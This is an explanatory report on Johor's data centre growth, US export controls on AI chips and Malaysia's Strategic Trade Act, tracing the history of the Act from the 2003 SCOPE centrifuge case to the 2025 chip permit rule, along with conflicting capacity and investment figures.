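# Malaysia's data centre boom and its response to US pressure over AI chip diversion

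## AI chips, data centres and the two sets of law that govern them

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, has become one of the largest data centre markets in Asia since 2019. By many accounts, a good part of its capacity serves Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American AI chips at home. An AI chip here means a processor designed for training and running AI models and covered by US export controls, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. The United States has pressed Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours to stop diversion, which is the transfer of these chips to buyers or countries that the export rules do not allow. Malaysia introduced a permit rule for the chips in July 2025. In November 2026 the United States added its own rule, which covers shipments to five countries, including Malaysia, and large-scale use of the chips by Chinese companies over a network.

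How quickly do countries that host data centres tighten their rules under US pressure, and does the tightening change who gets the computing power? Much depends on details such as who owns the servers in a particular hall and whether a chip has crossed a border.

### What an AI data centre contains, and who is who in it

The chips sit in servers, commonly eight to a server, and the servers sit in racks. Fast cabling joins the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model at once. The racks also need transformers and backup generators for power, and a cooling plant because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. The building and its power supply take a year or more to put up and stay in place, but the servers are far easier to move. A server with eight H100s costs a few hundred thousand dollars and fits on a pallet.

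The industry measures data centre capacity in megawatts because the power supply limits what a site can run, while the chips inside change every few years. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, so 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 of them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, US officials asked exporters in May 2025 to look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, since a site that size may offer access to a large number of chips. A site's capacity in megawatts limits how many chips it can run, but doesn't show how many have arrived or who owns them.

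Several companies usually share a site. A landowner, often a property developer, sells or leases the plot. The data centre operator owns the building, the power and the cooling, and lets out space. The tenant rents that space and often brings its own servers, which it may use itself or rent out. A tenant that sells computing power over the internet is a cloud provider. The end user is the company that uses the chips or their computing power. One firm can fill several of these roles. A large cloud company, for example, may own the land, the building and the servers. A chain can also involve five firms in four countries. The operator applied for the land, the electricity and the water, so the host government knows it best. The US government is mainly concerned with the end user, but the operator may never have seen the contract between the end user and the tenant.

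### What the United States restricts, and why its law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its main restrictions on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and the means of making them, according to the agency's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them where they matter for military advantage. A revision in October 2023 changed the performance thresholds and, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, added measures against circumvention, including a licence requirement that depends on where the buyer is headquartered.

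In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on some chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case, instead of presuming denial, on exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to buyers in China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the goods. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China and for the same chips when they go to China from a third country. An H200 shipment to China is therefore more likely to be approved if it leaves from the United States than if it leaves from Malaysia.

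The United States claims a say over shipments from Johor because its export rules apply to certain goods even when they are abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists what the rules cover, including "All U.S. origin items wherever located". That category alone would miss many AI chips, because the factories that make them are mostly in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore also covers a controlled chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on American tools and design software, so the rule covers practically every chip of interest. It applies whatever the destination, and the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting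 GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the November 2026 rule left this worldwide reach intact.

Once a chip is within the rules, three kinds of movement count:

- An export is a shipment out of the United States. If the chip merely passes through Singapore on its way to China, US law treats it as an export to China.
- A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user inside one foreign country. The chip need not move at all.

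Whether a chip covered by the rules needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the use. Before November 2026, BIS did not enforce a general licence requirement for AI chips bound for Malaysian-owned or American-owned data centres in Johor. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide requirement in January 2025, but nobody enforced it.

Host-country law also applies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that complying with either American or foreign law does not excuse anyone from the other. Inside Malaysia, however, American enforcement powers are much weaker than Malaysia's own. BIS may investigate abroad and check on shipments after delivery, but its regulations commit its officials to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. An American official has no authority to search a warehouse in Johor or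 hold a container at a Malaysian port. The United States can fine companies or cut them off from US goods, but it needs Malaysia's cooperation for inspections, seizures and arrests there. This is much of the reason it puts pressure on host governments.

### Three routes to a US chip in Southeast Asia

**Shipping on to China.** In the plainest form of diversion, a company in Malaysia imports servers, perhaps declaring that they are for a local data centre, and then sends them to China. US law applied throughout, because the second leg is a re-export that needs a licence, which BIS is presumed to refuse. Malaysian law also applied, but at first only in a general way, through the Strategic Trade Act, which has covered the export, transhipment, transit and brokering of sensitive goods since 2010. Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit specifically for US-origin AI chips to leave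 or pass through the country.

**Holding the chip in the host country.** A Chinese company sets up a Malaysian subsidiary, which buys servers and runs them in Malaysia. Although nothing goes to China, US law has required a licence since 17 November 2023 if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Malaysia's permit rule does not apply to this arrangement because the chips neither leave the country nor pass through it, which leaves US law as the only relevant export control.

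For about a year, exporters had some reason to doubt that the headquarters requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new section of the regulations. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the new rule's requirements, but it did not formally repeal the text. This left it unclear whether the older headquarters requirement was still in force. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied all along. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), described industry-wide confusion that could have led to inadvertent violations, and gave Malaysia and Singapore as examples of places where a buyer's address does not settle whether a licence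 is needed. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to obtain high-end chips.

Until further notice, the guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing chips they already had, provided they otherwise kept to the rules. BIS did not define the phrase, and Baker McKenzie (2026) thought it could cover several of the different businesses involved in a data centre. It is unclear whether a Chinese-owned tenant, as distinct from the owner of the building, could rely on this reprieve.

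**Renting the computing power remotely.** A company with no Chinese parent buys the chips and installs them in Johor, and a Chinese company pays to use them from Beijing. In reply to an October 2008 inquiry about grid and cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a firm providing computing capacity does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user, so the service falls outside the export rules. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) revisited that opinion when asked about software used in the cloud without a download, and reaffirmed it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the Washington law firm Wiley. Wiley concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centres from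 giving remote access to customers in countries to which the chips themselves could not go without a licence.

There were exceptions for weapons. Even in 2009 an American person could not knowingly provide computing services that would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied a similar test to AI training. An exporter might need a licence to supply a cloud provider if the exporter knew that the provider would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS added that it might put foreign firms that trained such models on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if they had broken no rule. The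 policy was unlikely to affect a supplier renting out chips for a chatbot or a video app.

Malaysia's permit rule did not cover remote rental either, because again nothing left the country. Before November 2026, then, neither country's export controls prevented remote rental for ordinary commercial work. Morrison Foerster warns, however, that the text of the November 2026 rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments of this sort, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not accept that all of them were lawful. Yet BIS itself calls the restriction a "new control" in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipment. Both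 descriptions suggest that remote rental was not already generally forbidden.

The last two routes can look the same to the end user, with the same engineers in Beijing using the same chips in the same building. But a Chinese subsidiary needed an American licence to buy the servers, which BIS would probably refuse, while a Singaporean or Malaysian firm could generally buy them and rent them out without one. Any company able to find a willing partner therefore had an obvious reason to rent, and even perfect policing of the host country's ports would not have changed that.

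### Requests, leaks and binding rules

One form of American pressure on host governments is a request from a US official, which creates no legal duty for anyone. Whether the host government complies depends on what it thinks will happen if it refuses. Diplomats often make these requests in private, so outsiders may learn of them months later or never.

A leaked draft creates no duty either, but it gives companies and governments a specific proposal to respond to. Before the November 2026 rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were finishing it, citing two people familiar with the process. After such a report, companies can rush their orders, and governments can lobby or act first in the hope of milder treatment. The final terms may differ from the draft, and some drafts never become rules.

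A binding rule changes what companies may lawfully do from a known date. BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. According to the web page that carries Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), only the journal's official editions give legal notice. A published rule can still be suspended, left unenforced or repealed. The 2025 document suspended for one year a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies that BIS had published about six weeks earlier, and the AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced until its repeal in November 2026.

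A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also binds companies and does not oblige the Malaysian government to do anything. It affects Malaysia indirectly, because data centres there may not get their chips. In the November 2026 rule, however, BIS lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

From here on, response time has two intervals. The first runs from a US request or threat to the host government's new rule, and the second from that rule to its first known enforcement. Suppose Washington publicly asks an invented country, Ruritania, on 1 March to stop re-exports of AI chips. Ruritania publishes a permit rule on 1 June, and its customs officers make the first known seizure under it on 1 December. The response time is 92 days to the rule and another 183 days to enforcement. Adding the two would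 hide the difference between a government that makes a rule quickly but does not enforce it and one that more slowly makes a rule it intends to enforce.

The measure depends on accurate dates. If American diplomats had already raised the matter privately on 1 January, Ruritania actually took 151 days to produce its rule. It might also have been planning the rule anyway, in which case the timing was a coincidence. The end date may be wrong too, because customs officers may stop shipments without announcing it. Where no enforcement has come to light, the second interval can only be given as a minimum, which grows by a day every day.

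## How Malaysia came to have an export control law, 2003 to 2024

In 2003, the United States began pressing Malaysia over trade in parts for uranium centrifuges. Malaysia took more than six years to pass a law in response, the Strategic Trade Act 2010. It used the same law for its July 2025 permit rule on AI chips, so the Act's wording still limits what Malaysian officials can do about them.

### Centrifuge parts from a factory in Shah Alam

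On 4 October 2003 investigators at the Italian port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and seized five containers bound for Libya. According to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, American and British intelligence agents had learned that the ship would leave a Persian Gulf state carrying centrifuge parts, and a US Navy ship escorted it to port. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactors or bombs. The parts were in wooden boxes with the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company. The smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, was behind the order.

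On 10 November, officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 visited the head of the Special Branch, the Malaysian police's intelligence arm, to ask for help. The Royal Malaysia Police published its findings on 20 February 2004 in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation*. SCOPE's factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff. It made 14 types of component for a one-off order worth about RM13 million (about $3.4 million at the time) and shipped them to Dubai in four lots between December 2002 and August 2003. The order came from B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. The police accepted that SCOPE's managers thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

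The case was awkward for the government because Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi's son was the biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. Abdullah told the police to investigate "without fear or favour", as AFP's *PM vows 'no favours' probe into son's alleged Libyan nuclear link* (2004) reported.

The Royal Malaysia Police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such components, and the police read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as covering nuclear materials but not this kind of equipment. Malaysian nuclear specialists who looked at photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they belonged in a centrifuge, because other industries use similar ones. Even a list of controlled goods might therefore have missed them. The police also rejected what they called a "unilateral approach", in which a few countries monopolise such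 investigations, and promised a full report to the International Atomic Energy Agency instead.

### Requests from Washington, 2003 to 2010

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Lieggi and Sabatini's *Malaysia's Export Control Law* (2010), Malaysia's first report to the UN under the resolution described export laws "based on economic reasons", and Malaysia said it needed no help. But the next year, on 5 October 2005, the Cabinet agreed that existing controls were inadequate and that Malaysia needed a comprehensive law, according to *Strategic Trade Act 2010* (2010), by the trade ministry, now the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI).

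Drafting then took more than four years. Leaked American cables help explain why, though they record only one side's version of each conversation. US Embassy Kuala Lumpur's *EXBS* (2007), a report on export control assistance, mentions a legal workshop that spring to support the drafting. That September a British diplomat told the embassy's adviser that his mission could not get any status report on the draft, according to another US Embassy Kuala Lumpur *EXBS* report. By May 2008 the Attorney General had a new draft in circulation. US Embassy Kuala Lumpur's *Ambassador and Attorney General Discuss ISA, Terrorism and Export Controls* (2008) records his complaint to the American ambassador, James Keith, that the involvement of some 40 agencies had greatly complicated the work. It also records Keith's regret that the Foreign Ministry had just cancelled a legal seminar.

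Malaysian leaders also distrusted the United States. US Embassy Kuala Lumpur's *Global Hawk, Malaysia and Nonproliferation Goals* (2008) described a "now five-year, interagency effort" to persuade Malaysia, with four years of technical help and involvement from the White House. It added that Malaysian leaders gave the United States no benefit of the doubt on the subject and attributed its objections to Iran's nuclear work to American designs on the Middle East. Lieggi and Sabatini note that Malaysia had also long regarded export controls as a threat to growth.

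Smugglers exploited the delay. When Dubai tightened its controls under American pressure, shipments bound for Iran moved to Malaysian ports. From August 2008 the United States charged, convicted or sentenced defendants in at least six cases of American military technology passing through Malaysia. It also acted directly against Malaysian companies, and in September 2008 the State Department told Malaysia's embassy in Washington that some of them would be added to the Entity List (US State Department 2008). In February 2009 Keith made the complaint public, saying in a speech that Malaysia needed the political will to make export controls a priority.

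In November 2009 Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on non-proliferation, visited Kuala Lumpur. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Licensing Board told him that the board had little oversight of sensitive goods in transhipment unless the supplier volunteered the information. Einhorn told the deputy trade minister, Mukhriz Mahathir, that there was concern about Malaysia becoming the "new Dubai" for illicit traders, and that controls had not hurt Hong Kong or Singapore. Mukhriz thought the export control bill might reach parliament before 23 December and hoped the law would be in force within six months, according to US Embassy Kuala Lumpur's *Malaysia* (2009).

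December passed without a bill. On Christmas Day, Malaysian authorities seized suspected dual-use equipment from a ship bound for the Middle East, which suggests that they could stop a cargo without the new law when they chose to. US Embassy Kuala Lumpur's *Malaysia* (2010) reports that on 15 January 2010 a senior Foreign Ministry official would say only that the bill would go to parliament "at the appropriate time". Ten weeks later, on 26 March, the Cabinet approved the bill. The lower house passed it on 5 April, a week before President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington.

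The government denied any connection with the summit, as Arms Control Wonk (2010) noted, but hardly anyone outside believed it. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*, suggested that the prime minister did not want to arrive empty-handed, and Lieggi and Sabatini counted the law among the "house gifts" that countries brought to Obama. The dates make it hard to believe that the summit had no effect on the timing of the vote, but it can't account for everything, because the Attorney General had a draft in 2008 and Mukhriz expected progress in 2009. The change of prime minister was probably more important, since the UN resolution and the smuggling cases had been there for years without producing a law. Najib Razak, who took office in April 2009, wanted warmer relations with Washington, and US Embassy Kuala Lumpur's *Scenesetter for Visit to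 Malaysia by Deputy U.S. Trade Representative Ambassador Marantis* (2010) called him more pragmatic than his predecessor.

Only the lower house had passed the bill when Najib took it to Washington. The upper house passed it on 6 May, it received royal assent on 2 June, and the government published the Act on 10 June 2010. Malaysia told the UN in a report, reproduced in UN Security Council (2016), that it had enforced the Act since 1 January 2011, but MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* says enforcement began on 1 April.

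Malaysia therefore published the law six years and seven months after the CIA and MI6 visit. The visitors had asked for help with an investigation, not for a law, so Resolution 1540 may be the fairer starting point, which makes the interval six years and one month. Counting from Einhorn's visit gives 219 days but ignores five years of earlier requests.

### How the Act works

The Act puts a Strategic Trade Controller inside MITI in charge of the system. The Controller's office, the Strategic Trade Secretariat, issues permits and leads audits and interdictions. It shares licensing with the Atomic Energy Licensing Board, the communications regulator and the health ministry's pharmaceutical division, according to Strategic Trade Secretariat (2020). Authorised officers, including police and customs officers, can search, seize and arrest without a warrant, intercept communications and demand access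 to computer data.

In practice, the Act mostly deals with strategic items, meaning goods and technology on the minister's official list. According to Conventus Law (2017), the list follows those of four international groups of supplier countries: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related technology. Exporting a listed item, transhipping it or bringing it in transit requires a permit, and MITI can ask for a statement of the end use. Transit includes cargo that never leaves the ship, but not a foreign ship's passage under international law. Sellers need a special permit to supply restricted buyers and may not supply anything to prohibited ones. Brokers, who arrange sales without necessarily handling the goods, must register.

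Section 12 is the catch-all control, which covers items that are not on any control list. It applies when an exporter knows, has reason to believe or has been told by the authorities that an item will or may be used for a "restricted activity". The exporter must then notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping. Officials decide whether to allow the shipment, and if they do, the exporter still needs a permit.

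A restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with someone engaged in such work. The definition does not cover conventional weapons or commercial computing, and the omission of computing became a problem when MITI applied section 12 to AI chips in 2025.

The SCOPE case shows how much depends on what the exporter knows. Section 12 would have covered the centrifuge parts even if they were not on any list, but SCOPE would have had a duty to notify only if its managers had reason for suspicion or officials had warned them. According to the police, the managers suspected nothing.

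The law allows heavy penalties. A person who knowingly breaks section 12 faces a fine of up to RM10 million (about $2.4 million), up to ten years in prison, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums are halved if the breach was unintentional, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). The Act of 2010 provided for death or life imprisonment if an unlawful arms shipment resulted in death, or a fine of at least RM30 million if the offender was a company. Prosecution requires the Public Prosecutor's written consent. Since 1 June 2022, the authorities have also been able, with the same consent, to settle some offences for a payment instead of going to trial, according to Malaysian slides that Singapore Customs (2022) published.

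### Permits and prosecutions before 2025

Malaysia has approved almost 38,000 permits since 2011. *Malaysia's Regulatory Updates* (Azrilah 2024), a presentation by the Deputy Strategic Trade Controller at a seminar in Singapore, lists 1,449 for 2011, a peak of 3,459 in 2020 and 3,080 for the first nine months of 2024. Exports under the Act were worth RM27.57 billion in 2023, or 1.93% of Malaysia's total exports.

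Nearly all of these permits were for ordinary exports from Malaysia. Of the 2,997 permits in 2023, only 29 were for transhipment and three for transit. That is very few for a major trading hub, especially under a law whose American backers worried mainly about transhipment. Perhaps few listed goods pass through Malaysian ports on their way elsewhere, or perhaps many do and nobody applies for a permit. The permit figures cannot show which is true, because they include only approvals and not cargo that needed a permit but moved without one.

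There is much less public evidence of enforcement. Azrilah described one case, in which officials used section 12 against a 52-metre crew boat, the Safir Kish 4. They worked from shared intelligence, decided that the catch-all applied and searched the vessel. The slides present this as the disruption of a proliferation network, but they give no date and mention no charges. They also contain no prosecution figures, and there seems to be no published official count. The lack of figures doesn't prove that Malaysia prosecuted nobody, and settlements since 2022 could have kept some cases out of court. But 14 years after parliament passed the Act, there is no reliable figure for the time between the Act and its first known enforcement.

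MITI was by then reviewing the whole Act. Azrilah listed 35 amendments and six new provisions, with a tentative start date of 1 January 2026, and the ministry took public comments until 23 January 2025, according to Baker McKenzie.

### UN sanctions and American ones

When American officials ask Malaysia to act against a company or bank on a US blacklist, Malaysia usually replies that it recognises only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council.

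In 2009, the United States was about to sanction First East Export Bank, the Malaysian subsidiary of an Iranian bank, and hoped that Malaysia would act too. The deputy governor of Malaysia's central bank told Einhorn's delegation that revoking the bank's licence without cause would be an unconstitutional taking of property. He said the central bank would close the business if it had evidence that could stand up in a Malaysian court, which ruled out classified intelligence. It would "make my day", he said, if the Americans supplied proof or got the parent bank onto the UN's list, the US Embassy in Kuala Lumpur reported.

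The subject came up again in May 2024, when Brian Nelson, the US Treasury's top sanctions official, visited the region. He said Iran relied on service providers in Malaysia to move its oil (Iran International, *Iran's Capacity to Move Oil Reliant on Malaysian Providers*, 2024). He also told a Malaysian news site that more money was flowing through the country's financial system to Iran and its allies, including Hamas (BenarNews, *Malaysia 'nicely' but firmly tells US off about sanctions against Iran*). The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, met Nelson on 9 May and repeated that Malaysia recognises only UN sanctions (Zolkepli and Zack, *Malaysia only recognises sanctions imposed by UN Security Council, says Home Minister*, 2024).

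Saifuddin's reasons were that Malaysia is a sovereign nation and that the problem needs a comprehensive effort, not a unilateral one. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had earlier rejected on legal grounds an American measure that the Senate had yet to pass. He told parliament that it was "unilateral and not valid" because UN members recognise only the Security Council's decisions, according to BenarNews' *US officials to discuss with Malaysia 'potential impact' of Iran sanctions' violations*.

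The American reply is known mainly from Saifuddin, who said that the delegation appreciated Malaysia's efforts and "respect our position", according to Newswav's *Malaysia only recognises UNSC sanctions, says Saifuddin after meeting US Treasury official* (2024). The New Straits Times reported that he also acknowledged American concerns about possible money laundering, so the meeting was less confrontational than the headlines suggested.

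The United States can respect Malaysia's position and still punish Malaysian companies itself. AIERASEAN describes a Treasury action against the supply of goods for weapons development, which put one Malaysian company on the US sanctions list along with more than 300 other entities in several countries. In Malaysia's view, such a listing has no legal force at home, but a listed company can still lose its American suppliers and its access to dollar payments. Malaysia's view also covers Western sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine, since Russia can veto any Security Council measure against itself.

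The Strategic Trade Act did not conflict with this position, because the Security Council had required every country to have such a law. MITI traces the Act to Resolution 1540 and does not mention the United States. The government could therefore pass the law Washington had wanted since 2003 and present it as a duty to the UN. No Security Council resolution backs the American limits on AI chips for China, and China could veto one.

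## Singapore's pause on new data centres and the growth of Johor, 2019 to 2026

Johor had almost no data centres in 2020. By the middle of 2026 its operating sites could supply about 1,110 megawatts (MW) to computing equipment, nearly as much as Singapore's, and developers had announced further projects with several times that capacity. The boom started with Singapore's decision to pause new data centres because of their electricity use.

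### Singapore's pause

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. The city imports both water and power, and data centres were using 7% of its electricity (Chandler, 2025, *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*).

The government lifted the pause in January 2022 but has rationed capacity ever since. In July 2023 it divided about 80 MW among four successful bids, and in May 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more. Johor, by comparison, opened more than 212 MW in the first half of 2026. Singapore also requires new projects to meet sustainability conditions. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, says in its *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) that Singapore's terms may work for some retail operators, which let space to many smaller customers. It says the terms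 suit hyperscalers less well. Hyperscalers are companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run computing services on a very large scale.

*Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes Johor as the overwhelming beneficiary of the pause, with $35 billion of investment. The dates suggest that the pause had a smaller effect than this implies. Johor had only 94 MW in 2023, so more than nine-tenths of its present capacity opened after Singapore had started approving projects again. Because data centres take time to build, developers must have chosen some of those sites during the pause. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a worldwide rush for computing power, far more than Singapore's small allotments could have satisfied. The pause probably explains why developers were already considering Johor when the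 rush began.

### What Johor had to offer

Johor had land for large data centres, and in the second quarter of 2026 three developers bought sites there of about 50 to 65 acres for between $71 million and $98 million each, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). The prices work out at roughly RM134 to RM160 a square foot, well above the 2025 average of RM86 for industrial land, a figure from JLL, another consultancy, reported in *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong, 2026).

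Even at those prices, land is a small part of the cost of a data centre. Princeton Digital Group, a Singaporean operator, is spending $1.5 billion on a 150 MW campus in Johor. Developers probably cared less about the price of a 50-acre plot than about finding one for sale so close to Singapore.

Electricity was also cheap in Malaysia, where AMRO found the lowest average tariff of the five main Southeast Asian economies it compared. A tariff revision in July 2025 may have raised data centres' bills by 10 to 14%, which would narrow this advantage.

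The speed of grid connection may have mattered more than the tariff, especially to developers with customers waiting. In 2023 Tenaga Nasional, the main electricity utility, introduced a "Green Lane Pathway" for data centres. According to Chandler, it aimed to cut the time to connect a site to the grid from more than three years to 12 months.

Johor is close to Singapore's undersea cables. Princeton Digital's campus is about 40 miles inland from the border crossing, a distance light in an optical fibre covers in about a third of a millisecond. Cloud services, online games and share trading need such short delays, but training an AI model does not, because the chips can work for days or weeks without exchanging messages with a distant user. As Chandler points out, Malaysia competes for training work with similar sites all over the world, and the cables give it little advantage.

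The federal government added tax incentives through its Digital Ecosystem Acceleration scheme. A new company can choose either a reduced tax rate of 10 or 15%, instead of the ordinary 24%, or an allowance worth 60 or 100% of its capital spending, which it deducts from taxable income. A company that spends RM1 billion and gets the full allowance could save up to RM240 million in tax.

AMRO also says Malaysia's neutrality attracts both American and Chinese investors. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba all came to Johor.

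### Why the capacity figures disagree

Johor's operating data centre capacity was about 10 MW in 2021, 94 MW in 2023, 397 MW in 2024, roughly 900 MW at the end of 2025 and 1,110 MW by mid-2026. These figures come from three firms, so year-to-year growth is only approximate.

Estimates of future capacity differ much more. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) cites the consultancy Knight Frank's estimate of an 8,542 MW pipeline, nearly three times Cushman & Wakefield's figure. The table lists the main counts for Johor in megawatts.

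| Firm that counted | Reported by | Date | Operating | Under construction | Planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC Byte | Chandler | 2024 | not separated | not separated | not separated | over 1,500 |
| Knight Frank | AMRO | 2024 | 397 | 899, including planned | in previous column | 1,296 |
| JLL | Ong | April 2026 | 850 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 5,350 |
| JLL | AsiaOne | July 2026 | about 875 (implied) | not separated | not separated | 7,000 |
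| Cushman & Wakefield | Yaacob | First half of 2026 | 1,110 | 602 | 2,486 | 4,198 |
| Knight Frank | TechRepublic | 2026 | 1,110 | 8,542, including planned | in previous column | 9,652 |

Chandler presents DC Byte's 1,500 MW as the power that Johor's facilities "can provide", but the figure almost certainly includes sites not yet built, since it is close to Knight Frank's total for the same year, which includes them. Comparing it with the 1,110 MW of 2026 would wrongly suggest that Johor's capacity had shrunk.

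Timing probably explains part of the gap between JLL's and Cushman & Wakefield's figures for operating capacity. Cushman & Wakefield put Johor at about 900 MW at the end of 2025, close to JLL's 850 MW in April. But timing doesn't explain why JLL's figures still implied only about 875 MW in July. JLL also said in April that Johor Bahru had added 574 MW in five years, which is hard to reconcile with 850 MW completed unless the two figures cover different areas or kinds of site. Knight Frank and Cushman & Wakefield both report 1,110 MW and a vacancy rate of 0.7%. Rival firms are unlikely to reach identical figures independently, so both may be using the same data.

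Estimates of capacity under construction depend more on the definition used. Cushman & Wakefield counts capacity as under construction only if work has begun on site and the developer has announced an opening date. It gives 1,039 MW for all of Malaysia, much less than the 1,800 MW that JLL gives for Johor alone. JLL may be counting whole campuses once work starts on the first building.

"Planned" is looser still, because Cushman & Wakefield includes projects that an operator has committed to and announced, even if no work has started. Knight Frank's 8,542 MW presumably also includes proposals at an earlier stage. None of these totals reflects the November 2026 US rule, after which financing for some projects reportedly stalled.

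Forecasts for the whole country differ in the same way. JLL expected Malaysia to reach 2,055 MW by the end of 2026, while Cushman & Wakefield forecast that it would pass 2,000 MW by 2028. AMRO projects 3,000 to 4,000 MW by 2029.

Johor's data centres have 1,110 MW of operating capacity, which could run something like 800,000 H100s if all of it went to them. The real number must be far lower, because many of the data halls hold ordinary cloud servers.

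### From RM1.25 billion to RM95.8 billion

The investment figures need even more care. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), the government's investment agency, reports the value of approved projects, which are proposals that a ministry or agency has granted a licence, permit or incentive. According to MIDA's *Malaysia Secures RM218.5 Billion in Approved Investments In 1h 2026* (2026), this value is what investors plan to spend on building and running a project, and projects usually take 18 to 24 months to get under way.

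Approved data centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion (about $300 million) in 2021 to RM95.8 billion (about $23.5 billion) in the first half of 2026. The later figure, which includes cloud computing, was 44% of all investment Malaysia approved in those six months.

Malaysia approved digital investments worth RM3.4 billion in 2021, RM80.8 billion in 2022 and RM60.5 billion in 2023. Data centres made up RM114.7 billion of the three-year total, according to MIDA's *Data centres make up the bulk of RM144.7b in approved digital investments* (2024). The trade minister's next total, reported in *Data centres account for 76% of Malaysia’s RM162b digital investments* (Lim and Jayanandan, 2024), implies about RM9 billion more for data centres in the first quarter of 2024.

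Approvals totalled RM50.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to a promotional article on Reuters' website, and RM85.4 billion in the first nine months, according to MIDA. Approvals in the first half of 2026 were therefore about 90% higher than a year earlier, though the 2025 figure may be based on a narrower definition of data centre projects.

Official totals also can't be added together, because the same project could appear in more than one. MITI counted 25 projects worth RM144.4 billion under the tax incentive scheme between 2021 and March 2025, according to Bernama's *Data Centre Investment Surges To RM144.4 Bln By March 2025* (2025). The Digital Ministry counted 27 projects worth RM225.97 billion since February 2025, when the government formed a task force to vet them, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026).

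In October 2024, MIDA (2024) said it had approved 12 data centre projects worth RM90.2 billion since 2021. Six of them, worth RM68.9 billion, were operating, including four in Johor. That is a good record, although the operating projects may not have spent all the money they promised.

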